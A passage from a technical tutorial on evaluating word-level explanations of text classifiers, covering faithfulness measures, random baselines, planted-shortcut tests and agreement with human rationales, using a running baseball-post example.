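It makes sense to check whether an explanation's words affect the classifier's output before comparing the explanation with a reference. If an explanation of the baseball post contains "maine" and a person's marks do not, either the method is wrong or the classifier learned to use an irrelevant word, and the person's marks can't show which. Deleting "Maine" lowers the probability of "baseball" from 0.93 to 0.83, so the classifier does use the word.

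A good match with a reference can also mislead. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text collections with human rationales, includes explanations of a classifier for reports of medical trials. Explanations based on attention, a network's internal weighting of words, scored 0.506 for agreement with human marks, while LIME and random weights both scored 0.014. Yet removing the words with the most attention affected the classifier's confidence no more than removing random words. The classifier was poor at its task, which may be part of the reason, but the agreement score did not reveal the problem.

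### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures that researchers still use. Both start from the probability of the predicted class for the full text:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the set)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(set alone)

High comprehensiveness means the classifier loses much of its confidence when the words are removed. Low sufficiency means the words alone nearly reproduce the original probability, so lower sufficiency is better despite the name.

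Deleting {pitcher, inning, maine} leaves a score of −1.9 and a probability of 0.13, so comprehensiveness is 0.93 − 0.13 = 0.80. Keeping only these words gives a score of 2.1 and a probability of 0.89, so sufficiency is 0.93 − 0.89 = 0.04. For {pitcher, inning, ball}, the words a person would mark, comprehensiveness is 0.73 and sufficiency is 0.10. The first set is more faithful on both measures, although people would like it less.

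| Set | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {pitcher, inning, maine} | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| {pitcher, inning, ball} | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Average of all 120 sets of three words | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| {dropped, ball} | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Average of all 45 sets of two words | 0.14 | 0.70 |

Either measure can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident after the words were removed, which is odd if they were the reason for the decision. Negative sufficiency is easier to explain, since the rest of the text may contain evidence against the class.

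Papers differ in how they report these numbers. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses the size of the change regardless of sign, so a set that raises the probability counts as a poor one. Sun uses a version for classifiers that return only labels. Comprehensiveness is 1 if the label changes when the words are removed, and sufficiency is 1 if the words alone keep the label, so here higher sufficiency is better. Both three-word sets in the table score 1 on both measures, which shows how much detail is lost without probabilities. Averages over many texts can still separate two methods.

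### Why the numbers need a random baseline

Larger sets have an unfair advantage. The set of all ten words in the baseball post has a comprehensiveness of 0.85 and a sufficiency of 0, better than any real explanation. A set therefore needs to be compared with random sets of the same size. In the table, {dropped, ball} does worse than the average random pair on both measures. The human set {pitcher, inning, ball} does far better than chance, and only one of the 120 possible sets of three words beats it.

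The baseline also shows how easily a particular classifier loses confidence. DeYoung and colleagues computed it for each collection by averaging ten runs with random weights. On film reviews, keeping random words gave a sufficiency of 0.330, so 0.112 was a good result for a method based on the model's internals. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, attention had a similar value, 0.122, but this was no better than random words.

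When a method returns weights instead of a set, someone has to choose how many words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues used the average number of words people had marked, or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In a ten-word text, these percentages round up to one, two and five words. The average comprehensiveness of the ranking pitcher, inning, maine, ball is 0.59. Swapping "maine" and "ball" doesn't change this average, because no cut-off falls between them. Averages are useful for comparing methods, but a set that a reader will see should also be tested at its actual size.

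Explanations made of phrase pairs contain more words than those made of single tokens, so Sun removed the same number of distinct tokens for each method and matched the average number in the random baseline. Otherwise, the longer explanations could have scored better just because of their length.

### The diagnostic study of 2020

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared explanation methods on three tasks and three types of neural network, including BERT. To measure faithfulness, they masked the words with the highest weights, in steps of 10% from none of the text to all of it, and recorded how fast the classifier's performance fell. They also tested whether the weights agreed with the words people had marked, whether they indicated the classifier's confidence, and whether similar models and similar texts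 received similar explanations.

Gradient-based methods, which use the model's internals to calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each word's embedding, did best. LIME, word omission and sampled Shapley values took longer and were considerably less faithful, although LIME had the highest average over all five properties in two of the nine combinations of task and network. For BERT on film reviews, word omission averaged 0.323 and sampled Shapley values 0.481, both below random weights at 0.517. The Shapley values may have scored low because these reviews averaged 835 tokens, and a fixed number of samples covers a long text poorly.

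High faithfulness and high agreement with people often did not go together, and Atanasova and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use one to estimate the other.

The ranking of methods is harder to rely on. DeYoung and colleagues had found LIME more faithful than simple gradients on the two collections that both studies used, film reviews and sentence pairs. On the sentence pairs, comprehensiveness was 0.437 for LIME and 0.180 for gradients. The two studies used different classifiers and measures, and minor settings also mattered. A gradient method produces a vector of numbers for each word, which researchers have to combine into one weight. On sentence pairs with BERT, the overall score of one such method was 0.364 when Atanasova and colleagues averaged the numbers and 0.796 when they used the vector's Euclidean length.

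### Planting a word with a known effect

Results like these are hard to settle as long as nobody knows which words the classifier really uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, got around this by planting the answer:

1. Choose a shortcut, such as an invented word that always goes with one label.
2. Add texts containing the shortcut to the training data, labelled as the shortcut requires. The data grew by 20% in their experiments.
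3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts whose labels depend only on the shortcut. The first should get nearly all of them right and the second about half.
5. Explain the first classifier's decisions and count how many of the planted words come out on top.

The fourth step is essential because a method that misses a word the classifier ignores hasn't made a mistake. Here the classifiers trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, and the others 50% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary texts barely changed.

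The simplest shortcut was a single word. In a harder version, a word determined the label only if a second word was also present. In another, the label depended on the order of two words. To stop the classifiers from treating every text with an invented word as special, Bastings and colleagues also put one word of each pair into ordinary texts without changing their labels. The table gives the share of planted words among the top one or two for BERT:

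| Texts | Method | Single word | Word with a second word | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| | Gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Long film reviews | LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| | Gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Wikipedia comments | LIME | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| | Gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The gradient method's success did not carry over to an LSTM, an older type of network. When the shortcut had two planted words, the gradient method found only about half of them on the LSTM, while LIME found between 66% and 85%. LIME needed enough altered copies. For ordered pairs in long reviews, it found 44% of the words with 100 copies, 70% with 1,000 and 71% with 3,000. A test with only one planted word is too easy, because a method that finds single words reliably may still miss half of a pair.

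These figures come from one training run per classifier, and the models are small by current standards. The test also covers only shortcuts strong enough to decide the label. "Maine" would fail the check in step 4, because a post with none of the other three baseball words scores only −1.4. The baseball classifier uses "Maine" but never decides on it alone. A method could pass every planted-word test and still miss words like this.

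Delaunay ran a version of this test on decision models from autumn 2026 without retraining them. He added a rule to the question telling the model to label a routine medical note "immediate" if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". He then kept only the cases in which the model followed the rule, which is again a check that the planted words matter. The smallest model followed it in 34% of cases and the larger ones in 88% to 97%. For each rule, the table gives the share of code words that each method ranked at the top:

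| Rule | Word omission | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Either of two | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Any of three | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Both of two | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

Word omission again misses words that can stand in for one another. LIME's weakness is more surprising. It probably arises because LIME gives the most weight to copies close to the original, which usually still contain at least one of the three words. LIME's score of 0.57 is less impressive given that random weights scored 0.41, though each row is based on only 22 to 28 decisions.

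Because the right answer is known, these cases can also test the measures themselves. With three interchangeable code words, comprehensiveness was correctly highest for KernelSHAP, the method that found all three (0.62, against 0.44 for both LIME and word omission). Delaunay also used a measure similar to sufficiency, adding words to an empty text in order of weight and averaging the resulting probabilities. KernelSHAP scored 0.93, word omission 0.90 and LIME 0.87, but even random weights scored 0.85, since one code word is enough for the decision. Sufficiency can't show that an explanation has left out other words that would also have been enough.

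The opposite experiment gives the classifier nothing to learn. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained models on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. The models did no better than chance, but the explanations from every method tested, including LIME and SHAP, still favoured certain positions or punctuation marks more regularly than chance would produce. Some of these preferences come from the models and some from the explanation methods. A word can therefore keep appearing in explanations even if the classifier learned nothing about the task from it.

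### When the test resembles the method

Comprehensiveness is measured by deleting an explanation's words and seeing how the classifier's output changes, but many methods choose the words in the same way. SEDC looks for sets of words whose removal changes the label, so every removal set it finds passes a test of whether removal changes the label. Anchors has the same advantage in a test of whether its words preserve the class, because it chooses them for that property.

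*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an even less informative test, which checks whether the weights add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty text. Shapley values always pass by definition. A nonsense explanation of the baseball post also passes if it gives "our" a weight of 0.85 and every other word 0.

The results depend on the kind of perturbation too. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, make this point about image classifiers and treat such measures as complementary evidence, not as conclusive. The same is true of text classifiers. When Delaunay deleted words from sentence pairs, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness was 0.658, against 0.195 for random weights. When he replaced the words with a mask symbol, KernelSHAP fell to 0.584 and random weights rose to 0.297.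 KernelSHAP's lead shrank from 0.46 to 0.29, partly because the symbol itself disturbed the model.

If a display states that deleting "pitcher" and "inning" changes the class, then deleting them is the right check, even though the method did the same thing. The overlap becomes a problem when someone uses the score to argue that one method is better than another. To compare them more fairly, one can remove words in a way neither method uses, such as infilling if both delete, and check whether the ranking holds. For a single set, a test that the search did not optimise is more informative. The removal set {pitcher, maine} has a sufficiency of 0.29, which shows that its two words alone also account for much of the decision.

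### When the two measures disagree

El Kacemi and colleagues trained a language model to predict which human rights applicants to the European Court of Human Rights alleged a state had violated. To try to make the model fairer, they trained another version with an extra penalty that pushed words with opposite meanings apart. The penalty didn't make the model fairer, and its effect on accuracy was within the variation between training runs. The comprehensiveness of SHAP explanations hardly changed, but sufficiency for the top 5% of tokens worsened from 0.128 to 0.170. Sufficiency worsened in all five training runs, and it also worsened when the researchers paired the words at random.

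SHAP did not necessarily become less faithful. The original model's sufficiency was 0.129 with 1% of the tokens kept and 0.128 with 10%. Most of the documents filled the model's limit of 512 tokens, so keeping about 50 tokens was no better than keeping about five. The model may have been responding mainly to the many mask symbols in its input, and the penalty may have changed that response rather than the quality of the explanations. Testing random sets of the same size would help distinguish these possibilities.

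Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, similarly interpret sufficiency as a measure of how much the remaining text matters, and consider it useful only for comparisons. They took words that people had marked in six tasks and measured their sufficiency for four language models, using the probability of the correct label. For BERT, average sufficiency was positive across tasks, meaning that the rest of the text raised this probability on average. For ModernBERT, a newer model of the same kind, it was negative overall, although the marked words were the same. In one film review, the words "the greatest family-oriented" gave a higher probability of "positive" than the full sentence did.

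Unlike Delaunay, Kamp and colleagues found that deleting and masking produced similar scores. The effect of the removal rule evidently varies between models.

Deletion can also show whether words matter to more than one model. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) used models to rate teachers' feedback in classroom transcripts. They removed up to ten sentences, chosen either by SHAP for a fine-tuned model or by a large language model asked to name the most influential ones. Removing SHAP's sentences typically changed the ratings more, and this effect carried over to other models. This supports SHAP, but a sentence that matters to every model is probably important for the task, so removing it reveals little about what sets one model apart. A quirk like "maine" might matter to only one classifier, and an explanation that correctly found it would then score badly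 on a test across models.

### The dispute over large language models

Researchers still apply both measures to large language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, uses them to test LIME and KernelSHAP on 200 texts per collection. It assigns weights to words in both the prompt and the text, which matters because an instruction can influence the answer as much as the text.

In their July 2026 position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that tests of this kind are unreliable for large language models, mainly because a model may ignore the text and answer from stored knowledge. For example, it may still predict the same sentiment when the text no longer contains any words that express sentiment. They also point out that the same input can produce different answers, that a missing comma can change an answer, and that a model may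 refuse to respond to a damaged text.

The objections concern explanations that a language model writes about its own answers, but most apply equally to word sets. Some have practical remedies. Repeating queries shows how much a model's answers vary, and some models' answers don't vary at all. Delaunay got identical outputs whenever he repeated a query. Refusals can be counted separately so they aren't mistaken for a change of class. A model that reacts to any small edit will also react when random words are missing, so the baseline will reflect this.

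The argument about stored knowledge is more serious, but it doesn't show that the test has failed. If the answer stays the same without the words, the model didn't need them, and an explanation that presents them as necessary is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged prediction can itself be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. The argument does show that low comprehensiveness has several possible causes, which the number alone doesn't distinguish.

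One more query often does. Suppose a model gives a review a probability of 0.90 for "negative", and deleting the explanation's words lowers this only to 0.87. The next step is to delete the whole review and leave only the question:

- If the probability is still about 0.85, the model hardly needed the review, and no set of words from it can explain much of the decision.
- If the probability drops to 0.30 but the set alone brings it back to 0.88, the words are enough for the decision and other words in the review can replace them.
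- If the probability drops to 0.30 and the set alone leaves it there, the explanation has probably picked the wrong words.

For the baseball post, the probability with no text is 0.08, so the full text accounts for 0.85 of the original 0.93. The set {pitcher, inning, maine} accounts for 0.80 of that. If a language model's probability is already 0.85 with no text, a comprehensiveness of 0.04 could be nearly all there is to explain.

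## Comparing the set with words that people marked

Once deletion has shown which words matter to the classifier, comparing them with a human rationale can show whether a person would have given the same reasons. For the baseball post, a person marks {pitcher, inning, ball}, while the three words with the highest attributions are {pitcher, inning, maine}. The sets share two words out of three. The explanation correctly includes "Maine" because the classifier does use that word, so the mismatch comes from a flaw in the classifier rather than in the explanation.

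### How instructions shape the marks

People asked to mark the "important" words can interpret the request in many ways. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, had crowd workers mark 100 film-review sentences under different instructions, with three workers per sentence. When told to mark words that support the reviewer's sentiment, workers marked 36% of the words on average. When told to mark words whose removal would make them less confident about the sentiment, they marked 21%, and they agreed with one another more than under any other instruction. When the instructions included sample annotations that highlighted whole phrases, they marked 45%.

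Someone told to mark only enough of the baseball post to justify the label might stop at {pitcher, inning}. An explanation that also contains "ball" would then lose points, even though "ball" is also good evidence for the label. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, warns against using such partial marks to score explanations that are meant to be complete, and asks researchers to publish the exact instructions they gave. DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence in some of their test texts, because the original marks were not necessarily complete.

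Who chooses the label also matters. In *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media*, Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl (2026) gave three annotators each tweet with its class, such as "infrastructure damage". In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) let annotators pick the label first, because people often make mistakes when they explain someone else's choice. But annotators agree less when they also choose the label. In *ER-Test* (2022), the overlap between their marks was 0.66, compared with 0.78 when they only marked words.

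Marks are a suitable reference only if they justify the class that the classifier chose. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 99,125 passages that specialists had highlighted in cancer pathology reports. The passages had about 14 words each, and the reports had nearly 580. The specialists were checking an automatic coding program's diagnoses, and they highlighted evidence when they disagreed with it. Their marks support the diagnosis the program should have chosen, so a good explanation of its actual choice ought to look different.

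Careless work is another problem. Chiang and Lee warned workers that they would reject any submission without a marked word. In a second task, which used common-sense questions, 17% of the submissions from workers with an approval rate above 80% were still empty. Among workers with a rate above 95%, only 1.7% of submissions were empty, but some of these workers marked only the first word or random words like "the" and "is". Chiang and Lee eventually chose workers by hand after a trial task.

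### Merging several people's marks

Suppose three people mark the baseball post:

- Ann marks {pitcher, inning}.
- Ben marks {pitcher, inning, ball}.
- Cleo marks {pitcher, ball, dropped}.

A majority vote keeps {pitcher, inning, ball}, the reference used so far. The union, which keeps every word that anyone marked, adds "dropped". A graded reference keeps each word's share of the votes: 1 for "pitcher", 0.67 for "inning" and "ball", and 0.33 for "dropped". A simple score for a set against this reference is the total number of votes for its words. The set {pitcher, inning, maine} has 5 of the 8 votes, and the best possible set of three words has 7.

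Small details of the rule can change the reference. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps a word if at least half of the annotators who marked anything chose it. If three annotators all mark something, a word needs two votes. If one of them marks nothing, a word needs only one vote, so the reference becomes the union of the words the other two marked.

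A majority vote can also remove the reasons for a minority's label. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a post that two annotators labelled as hate speech and a third labelled as merely offensive. The union of the words they marked contains nine words, and the majority vote keeps six of them. Only the third annotator marked the three words that the vote removes, which include "refugees" and "idiot".

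### Measures for sets and rankings

Four measures compare a set with a reference:

- *Precision* is the share of the explanation's words that people marked.
- *Recall* is the share of the marked words that the explanation contains.
- *F1* combines the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- *Jaccard overlap*, or intersection over union (IoU), is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sets together.

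The sets {pitcher, inning, maine} and {pitcher, inning, ball} share two words and contain four distinct words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67 and the Jaccard overlap is 0.50. Precision, recall and F1 are always equal when both sets have the same size. The sizes match in many studies because researchers often cut a list of weights to as many words as people marked, as *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) does. This makes the comparison simple, but it relies on the number of marked words, which the explanation method would not have in practice.

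| Set | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {pitcher, inning, maine} | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| {pitcher, inning, dropped} | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| {pitcher, inning, ball} | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| {pitcher, inning} | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| All ten words | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Average of all 120 sets of three words | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

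Two more measures use the full ranking, so they don't need a cut-off. *Average precision* is the mean of the precisions computed at each marked word in the ranking. In the ranking pitcher, inning, maine, ball, the marked words are in places 1, 2 and 4. The precision is 1/1 at "pitcher", 2/2 at "inning" and 3/4 at "ball", so the average is 0.92. Many papers call this measure AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve.

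*ROC-AUC* is the chance that a marked word has a higher weight than an unmarked one, with ties counting half. The post has three marked and seven unmarked words, which makes 21 pairs. Only one pair is in the wrong order, because the unmarked word "maine" has a higher weight than the marked word "ball", so ROC-AUC is 20/21, or about 0.95.

Both values look much better than 0.67, although they describe the same explanation. The ranking measures reward placing "ball" just below the cut-off and the six idle words at the bottom, which does not help a reader who sees only the three-word set.

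### One name for several formulas

Papers often report a measure called "IoU-F1", and its meaning varies. For the baseball post, four definitions give three different results:

- DeYoung and colleagues compare stretches of text. A stretch counts as a match if its overlap with a marked stretch is greater than 0.5, and F1 is computed from the matches. The result is 0.67.
- Jakobsen and colleagues give a text 1 point if its Jaccard overlap is at least 0.5 and 0 points otherwise. The baseball post only just reaches the threshold, so the result is 1.
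- Muscato and colleagues give the formula 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which is 0.67. This is always identical to ordinary F1 for a single text. Their results for the two measures differ widely, so their program probably used a threshold, which they also mention.
- Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, select every word whose weight is at or above the median for the text and report the plain Jaccard overlap. Six of the ten weights are 0, so the median is 0, the rule selects the whole post, and the result is 0.30.

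The median rule always selects at least half of the words. If people mark 30% of a text, even a perfect ranking can score at most 0.60. Readers therefore can't compare values from different papers without first comparing the formulas.

### How much agreement comes from chance

On average, a random set of three words from the baseball post has a precision score of 0.30 in the simple sense, since three of the ten words are marked, and a Jaccard overlap of 0.20. Of the 120 possible sets, 22 share at least two words with the person's marks, so a random set does at least as well as {pitcher, inning, maine} 18% of the time. A good score on one short text is therefore weak evidence, and averages over many texts are more reliable.

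The ranking measures have different chance levels. For ROC-AUC it is 0.5 whatever the text, which is why LIME's scores far below 0.5 in the LIME-LLM comparison looked like a sign error. For average precision it depends on the text. A random ranking of N words, R of them marked, is expected to score

[H + (N − H)(R − 1)/(N − 1)] / N

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For the baseball post this gives 0.45, well above the 0.30 one might expect. For a text of 100 words with 30 marked it is 0.33.

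Cohen's kappa corrects for chance directly:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The explanation matches the person's marks on eight of the ten words: both include "pitcher" and "inning", and both leave out six others. Two random sets of three words would match on 58% of the words on average, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.52. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, prefer kappa to F1 because it corrects for chance agreement. If two people each mark a random half of a long text, their F1 is about 0.5 but their kappa is about 0.

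### People's agreement as a yardstick

If people mark different words, no explanation can match all of them, so we also measure how well people match one another. The average Jaccard overlap between the sets that Ann, Ben and Cleo marked is 0.47. The average overlap between the explanation {pitcher, inning, maine} and each of their sets is 0.46. By this standard, the explanation matches a person's marks about as well as another person's marks do, even though it contains a word that none of the three marked.

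Published agreement figures are often higher than this kind of comparison would give. For film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71, but they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks. Doing the same with Ann, Ben and Cleo raises their average overlap from 0.47 to 0.72. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports agreement of 0.84 for sentiment and 0.64 for grammar on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. In both cases, two people checked marks that a language model had drafted, and a shared draft makes agreement easier. Alpha was 0.46 for hate speech, where people made the marks themselves.

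The words people mark also differ from the words they look at most when reading. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* compared marks on film-review sentences with eye-tracking data and with attributions for RoBERTa. Marked words agreed less with the words people looked at most (kappa 0.31) than with the model's attributions (kappa 0.46). Eye movements also depend on things like word length, so this doesn't show that the model reads as people do. The results do suggest that marks are reasons people give when asked, which may differ from what guided their judgement.

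The choice of instructions can even change which explanation method wins. Chiang and Lee compared five methods with the marks from each version of their task:

| Method | Marks from the "removal" instruction | Marks after examples with whole phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Gradient | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Word omission | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The numbers are kappas, and they overstate agreement because Chiang and Lee took the best match among three annotators for each sentence. Integrated Gradients matches one set of marks better than the simple gradient method does and the other set worse, although the classifier and the explanations are the same in both comparisons.

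### Why a faithful explanation can score badly

The set {pitcher, inning, dropped} gets exactly the same agreement scores as {pitcher, inning, maine}, but only the second describes the classifier correctly, because the classifier uses "maine" and ignores "dropped". The set {pitcher, inning, ball} scores a perfect 1.00 but doesn't show the classifier's fault, which is its reliance on "maine". A researcher who picked an explanation method by its agreement with people would therefore choose one that leaves out "maine".

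For this post, an accurate list of the three largest contributions can reach an F1 of at most 0.67. Only a better classifier or a less accurate explanation would raise the score. The same is true of the ranking. The classifier's actual weights score 0.92 and 0.95, and a method that scored 1.00 would have incorrectly ranked "ball" above "maine".

A low score therefore has at least three possible causes. The explanation may be wrong, the classifier may rely on odd words, or the reference may be incomplete or tied to a different label. Deleting the unmatched words is the quickest way to tell the first two apart. Deleting "Maine" lowers the classifier's score, while deleting "dropped" changes nothing. If an unmatched word does matter, someone who knows the subject can decide whether the classifier is at fault or the annotators missed a good reason.

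The problem is worse when the classifier's decision is wrong. A person would mark nothing in the post about the glass pitcher from Maine, so precision is 0 and recall is undefined. Many studies avoid this by scoring only correct decisions, as Rawal and colleagues did for their legal cases.

A better classifier also doesn't necessarily agree more with people. Jakobsen and colleagues examined 16 language models and found that the larger ones generally classified better, but their explanations tended to agree less with people's marks. The larger models may use less obvious evidence, or the explanation methods may work less well on them, and agreement scores alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

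### When annotators disagree about hate speech

Muscato and colleagues (May 2026) studied how these measures behave when there is no single correct set of words. They used English posts from *HateXplain* (2020), each marked by three people, and Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians, marked by two experts. The average overlap between the words annotators marked was 0.35 in English and 0.67 in Portuguese.

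They trained BERT models to pay attention to the words people had marked, then treated the attention weights as the explanation. During training, the reference was either the majority's words, the union, a random sample of words or the graded votes. They scored the results with IoU-F1, which needs a fixed set, and with AUPRC, which they used to compare the attention weights with the graded votes. For one of their two training methods, the results were:

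| Reference used in training | English IoU-F1 | English AUPRC | Portuguese IoU-F1 | Portuguese AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.484 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.763 |
| Random words | 0.557 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.694 |
| Graded votes | 0.530 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.814 |

Graded votes gave the best AUPRC in English, where people disagreed most. In Portuguese, the words marked by the majority did best on both measures. Muscato and colleagues conclude that both kinds of measure favour references that preserve disagreement, but these figures support that only for AUPRC in English. Each result comes from a single random seed, so small differences may not hold with other seeds.

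In English, a model trained on randomly sampled words got the highest IoU-F1 score of all, which is a reason to doubt that IoU-F1 shows how well a model has learned people's reasons. AUPRC at least ranked that model last.

With the other training method, switching from the majority's words to the union raised IoU-F1 on the English posts from 0.141 to 0.495 but cut AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.239. A researcher who reported only IoU-F1 could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one who reported only AUPRC. Across about ten versions of the models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.01 in English and 0.35 in Portuguese, though ten versions are too few for a precise estimate.

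A sensible report includes one measure for the set that readers will see, one for the ranking, and the agreement between annotators. If agreement is low, scoring the explanation against each annotator's marked words separately shows whether it matches some annotators well or all of them badly.

### Unequal agreement across groups

An average can hide that an explanation matches some people's reasons better than others'. Jakobsen and colleagues recruited 744 annotators in six groups, defined by two age ranges and three ethnic groups. They compared marks only on texts that all six groups had labelled the same way, so that differences in the label couldn't explain differences in the words. The marks still differed between groups, and on reviews, those of young Black annotators were the least like the others.

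The models' explanations matched older annotators better than younger ones within each ethnic group, except among white annotators on film reviews. The average gap in F1 between the best- and worst-matched groups was 0.054, and the average F1 was only 0.29. Each text had one annotator per group, so some of the gap on any text comes from individual differences. Comparing the explanations with words marked mostly by one group would not show this pattern.

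In October 2026, Talukdar and colleagues looked instead at the groups that hateful posts target. They measured the average AUPRC for *HateXplain* posts about each of eight groups. For BERT explained with Integrated Gradients, it ranged from 0.58 for posts about women to 0.47 for posts about refugees. The gap is 0.11, although they report 0.08. With SHAP, it ranged from 0.45 for posts about Arabs to 0.37 for posts about Jews.

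To narrow the gap, they retrained RoBERTa with two extra goals. One rewarded the model for predicting the words people had marked, and the other penalised it for representing texts in a way that revealed the targeted group. Each part did something different:

| Training | AUPRC with SHAP | Gap between groups with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| With marked words | 0.50 | 0.043 |
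| With the penalty for revealing the group | 0.49 | 0.028 |
| With both | 0.52 | 0.020 |

The evidence for a gap is stronger with Integrated Gradients than with SHAP. For SHAP, the differences between groups were not statistically significant even before retraining (p = 0.10 for BERT and 0.071 for RoBERTa), so the lack of significance afterwards does not show that retraining worked. Some groups also had few posts, which makes their averages less certain.

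Chance may also account for part of the gap. In a post of 20 words, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.31 if people marked four words and 0.48 if they marked eight. If annotators mark more words in posts about one group than another, a gap will appear even when the explanations are equally good. Comparing each group's score with its own random baseline would show how much of the gap remains.

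Retraining also produces a new classifier, so the higher scores can't show that the old one's explanations were wrong. The scores may be higher because the new classifier uses more sensible evidence. Deleting the highlighted words for each group would help to test this.

### When the classifier names its own reasons

A language model can classify a text and then list the words that decided its choice. This takes one extra question instead of hundreds of altered copies of the text. Brandl and Eberle tested this on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. For film reviews and news articles, the models first chose a class and, if the class was correct, had to return words or passages from the text as evidence. For claims about the climate, they picked out the evidence before judging the claim. Brandl and Eberle compared the models' evidence with what people had marked.

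| Task | Kappa between the model's words and people's |
|---|---|
| English film-review sentences | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News articles, signs of excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| News articles, signs of physical or sexual violence | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| News articles, abusive working and living conditions | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| News articles, abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Evidence for or against claims about the climate | 0.12 to 0.24 |

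Agreement was higher where a few obvious words are enough to determine the label, such as "hours" and "day" for overtime. Longer texts made the task harder, and the news articles averaged 945 tokens, compared with about 21 for the film-review sentences. The low values for climate claims are weaker evidence against the sets because the three human annotators also agreed little with one another, with an average kappa of 0.36.

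Brandl and Eberle also computed attributions with two methods that use the model's internals. These methods often gave the most weight to formatting, such as the marker that opens the input, or to source labels and dates. In the news articles, common words like "the" made up about 35% to 38% of the words that the models listed as most influential, 34% to 39% of the words that people marked, and only 12% to 25% of the most influential words in the attributions. The words that a model lists therefore resemble the words that people mark more closely than the computed ones do.

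The words the models named were also at least as faithful as the words people marked. When Brandl and Eberle masked the named words, the model's preference for the correct answer usually fell faster than when they masked people's words, and faster at first than with the attributions. However, they had sorted the named words and people's words by how much damage masking them did, but used the attribution methods' own rankings. When they masked the named words in random order, the preference fell much less sharply at first. The test shows that the models' lists contain influential words, but it gives those lists an advantage over the attributions.

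Some researchers try to train models to give more faithful answers. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used an attribution method to find the most influential word in each text and trained models to name it. The goal was to improve on the models' original answers, since there are no fully faithful examples to train on. If the attribution method consistently misses certain influential words, the training data can miss them too.

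A language model asked to name the reasons for its decision is answering a new question, and it was trained on many human explanations. If it had learned to use the word "Maine" in the same way as the baseball classifier, it might still answer {pitcher, inning, ball}. That answer would agree perfectly with the person's marks. It would also pass a faithfulness test, because deleting the three words would lower the probability by 0.73. Finding the omission of "Maine" requires deleting words that the model did not name.

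## Comparing the set with the name or description of the class

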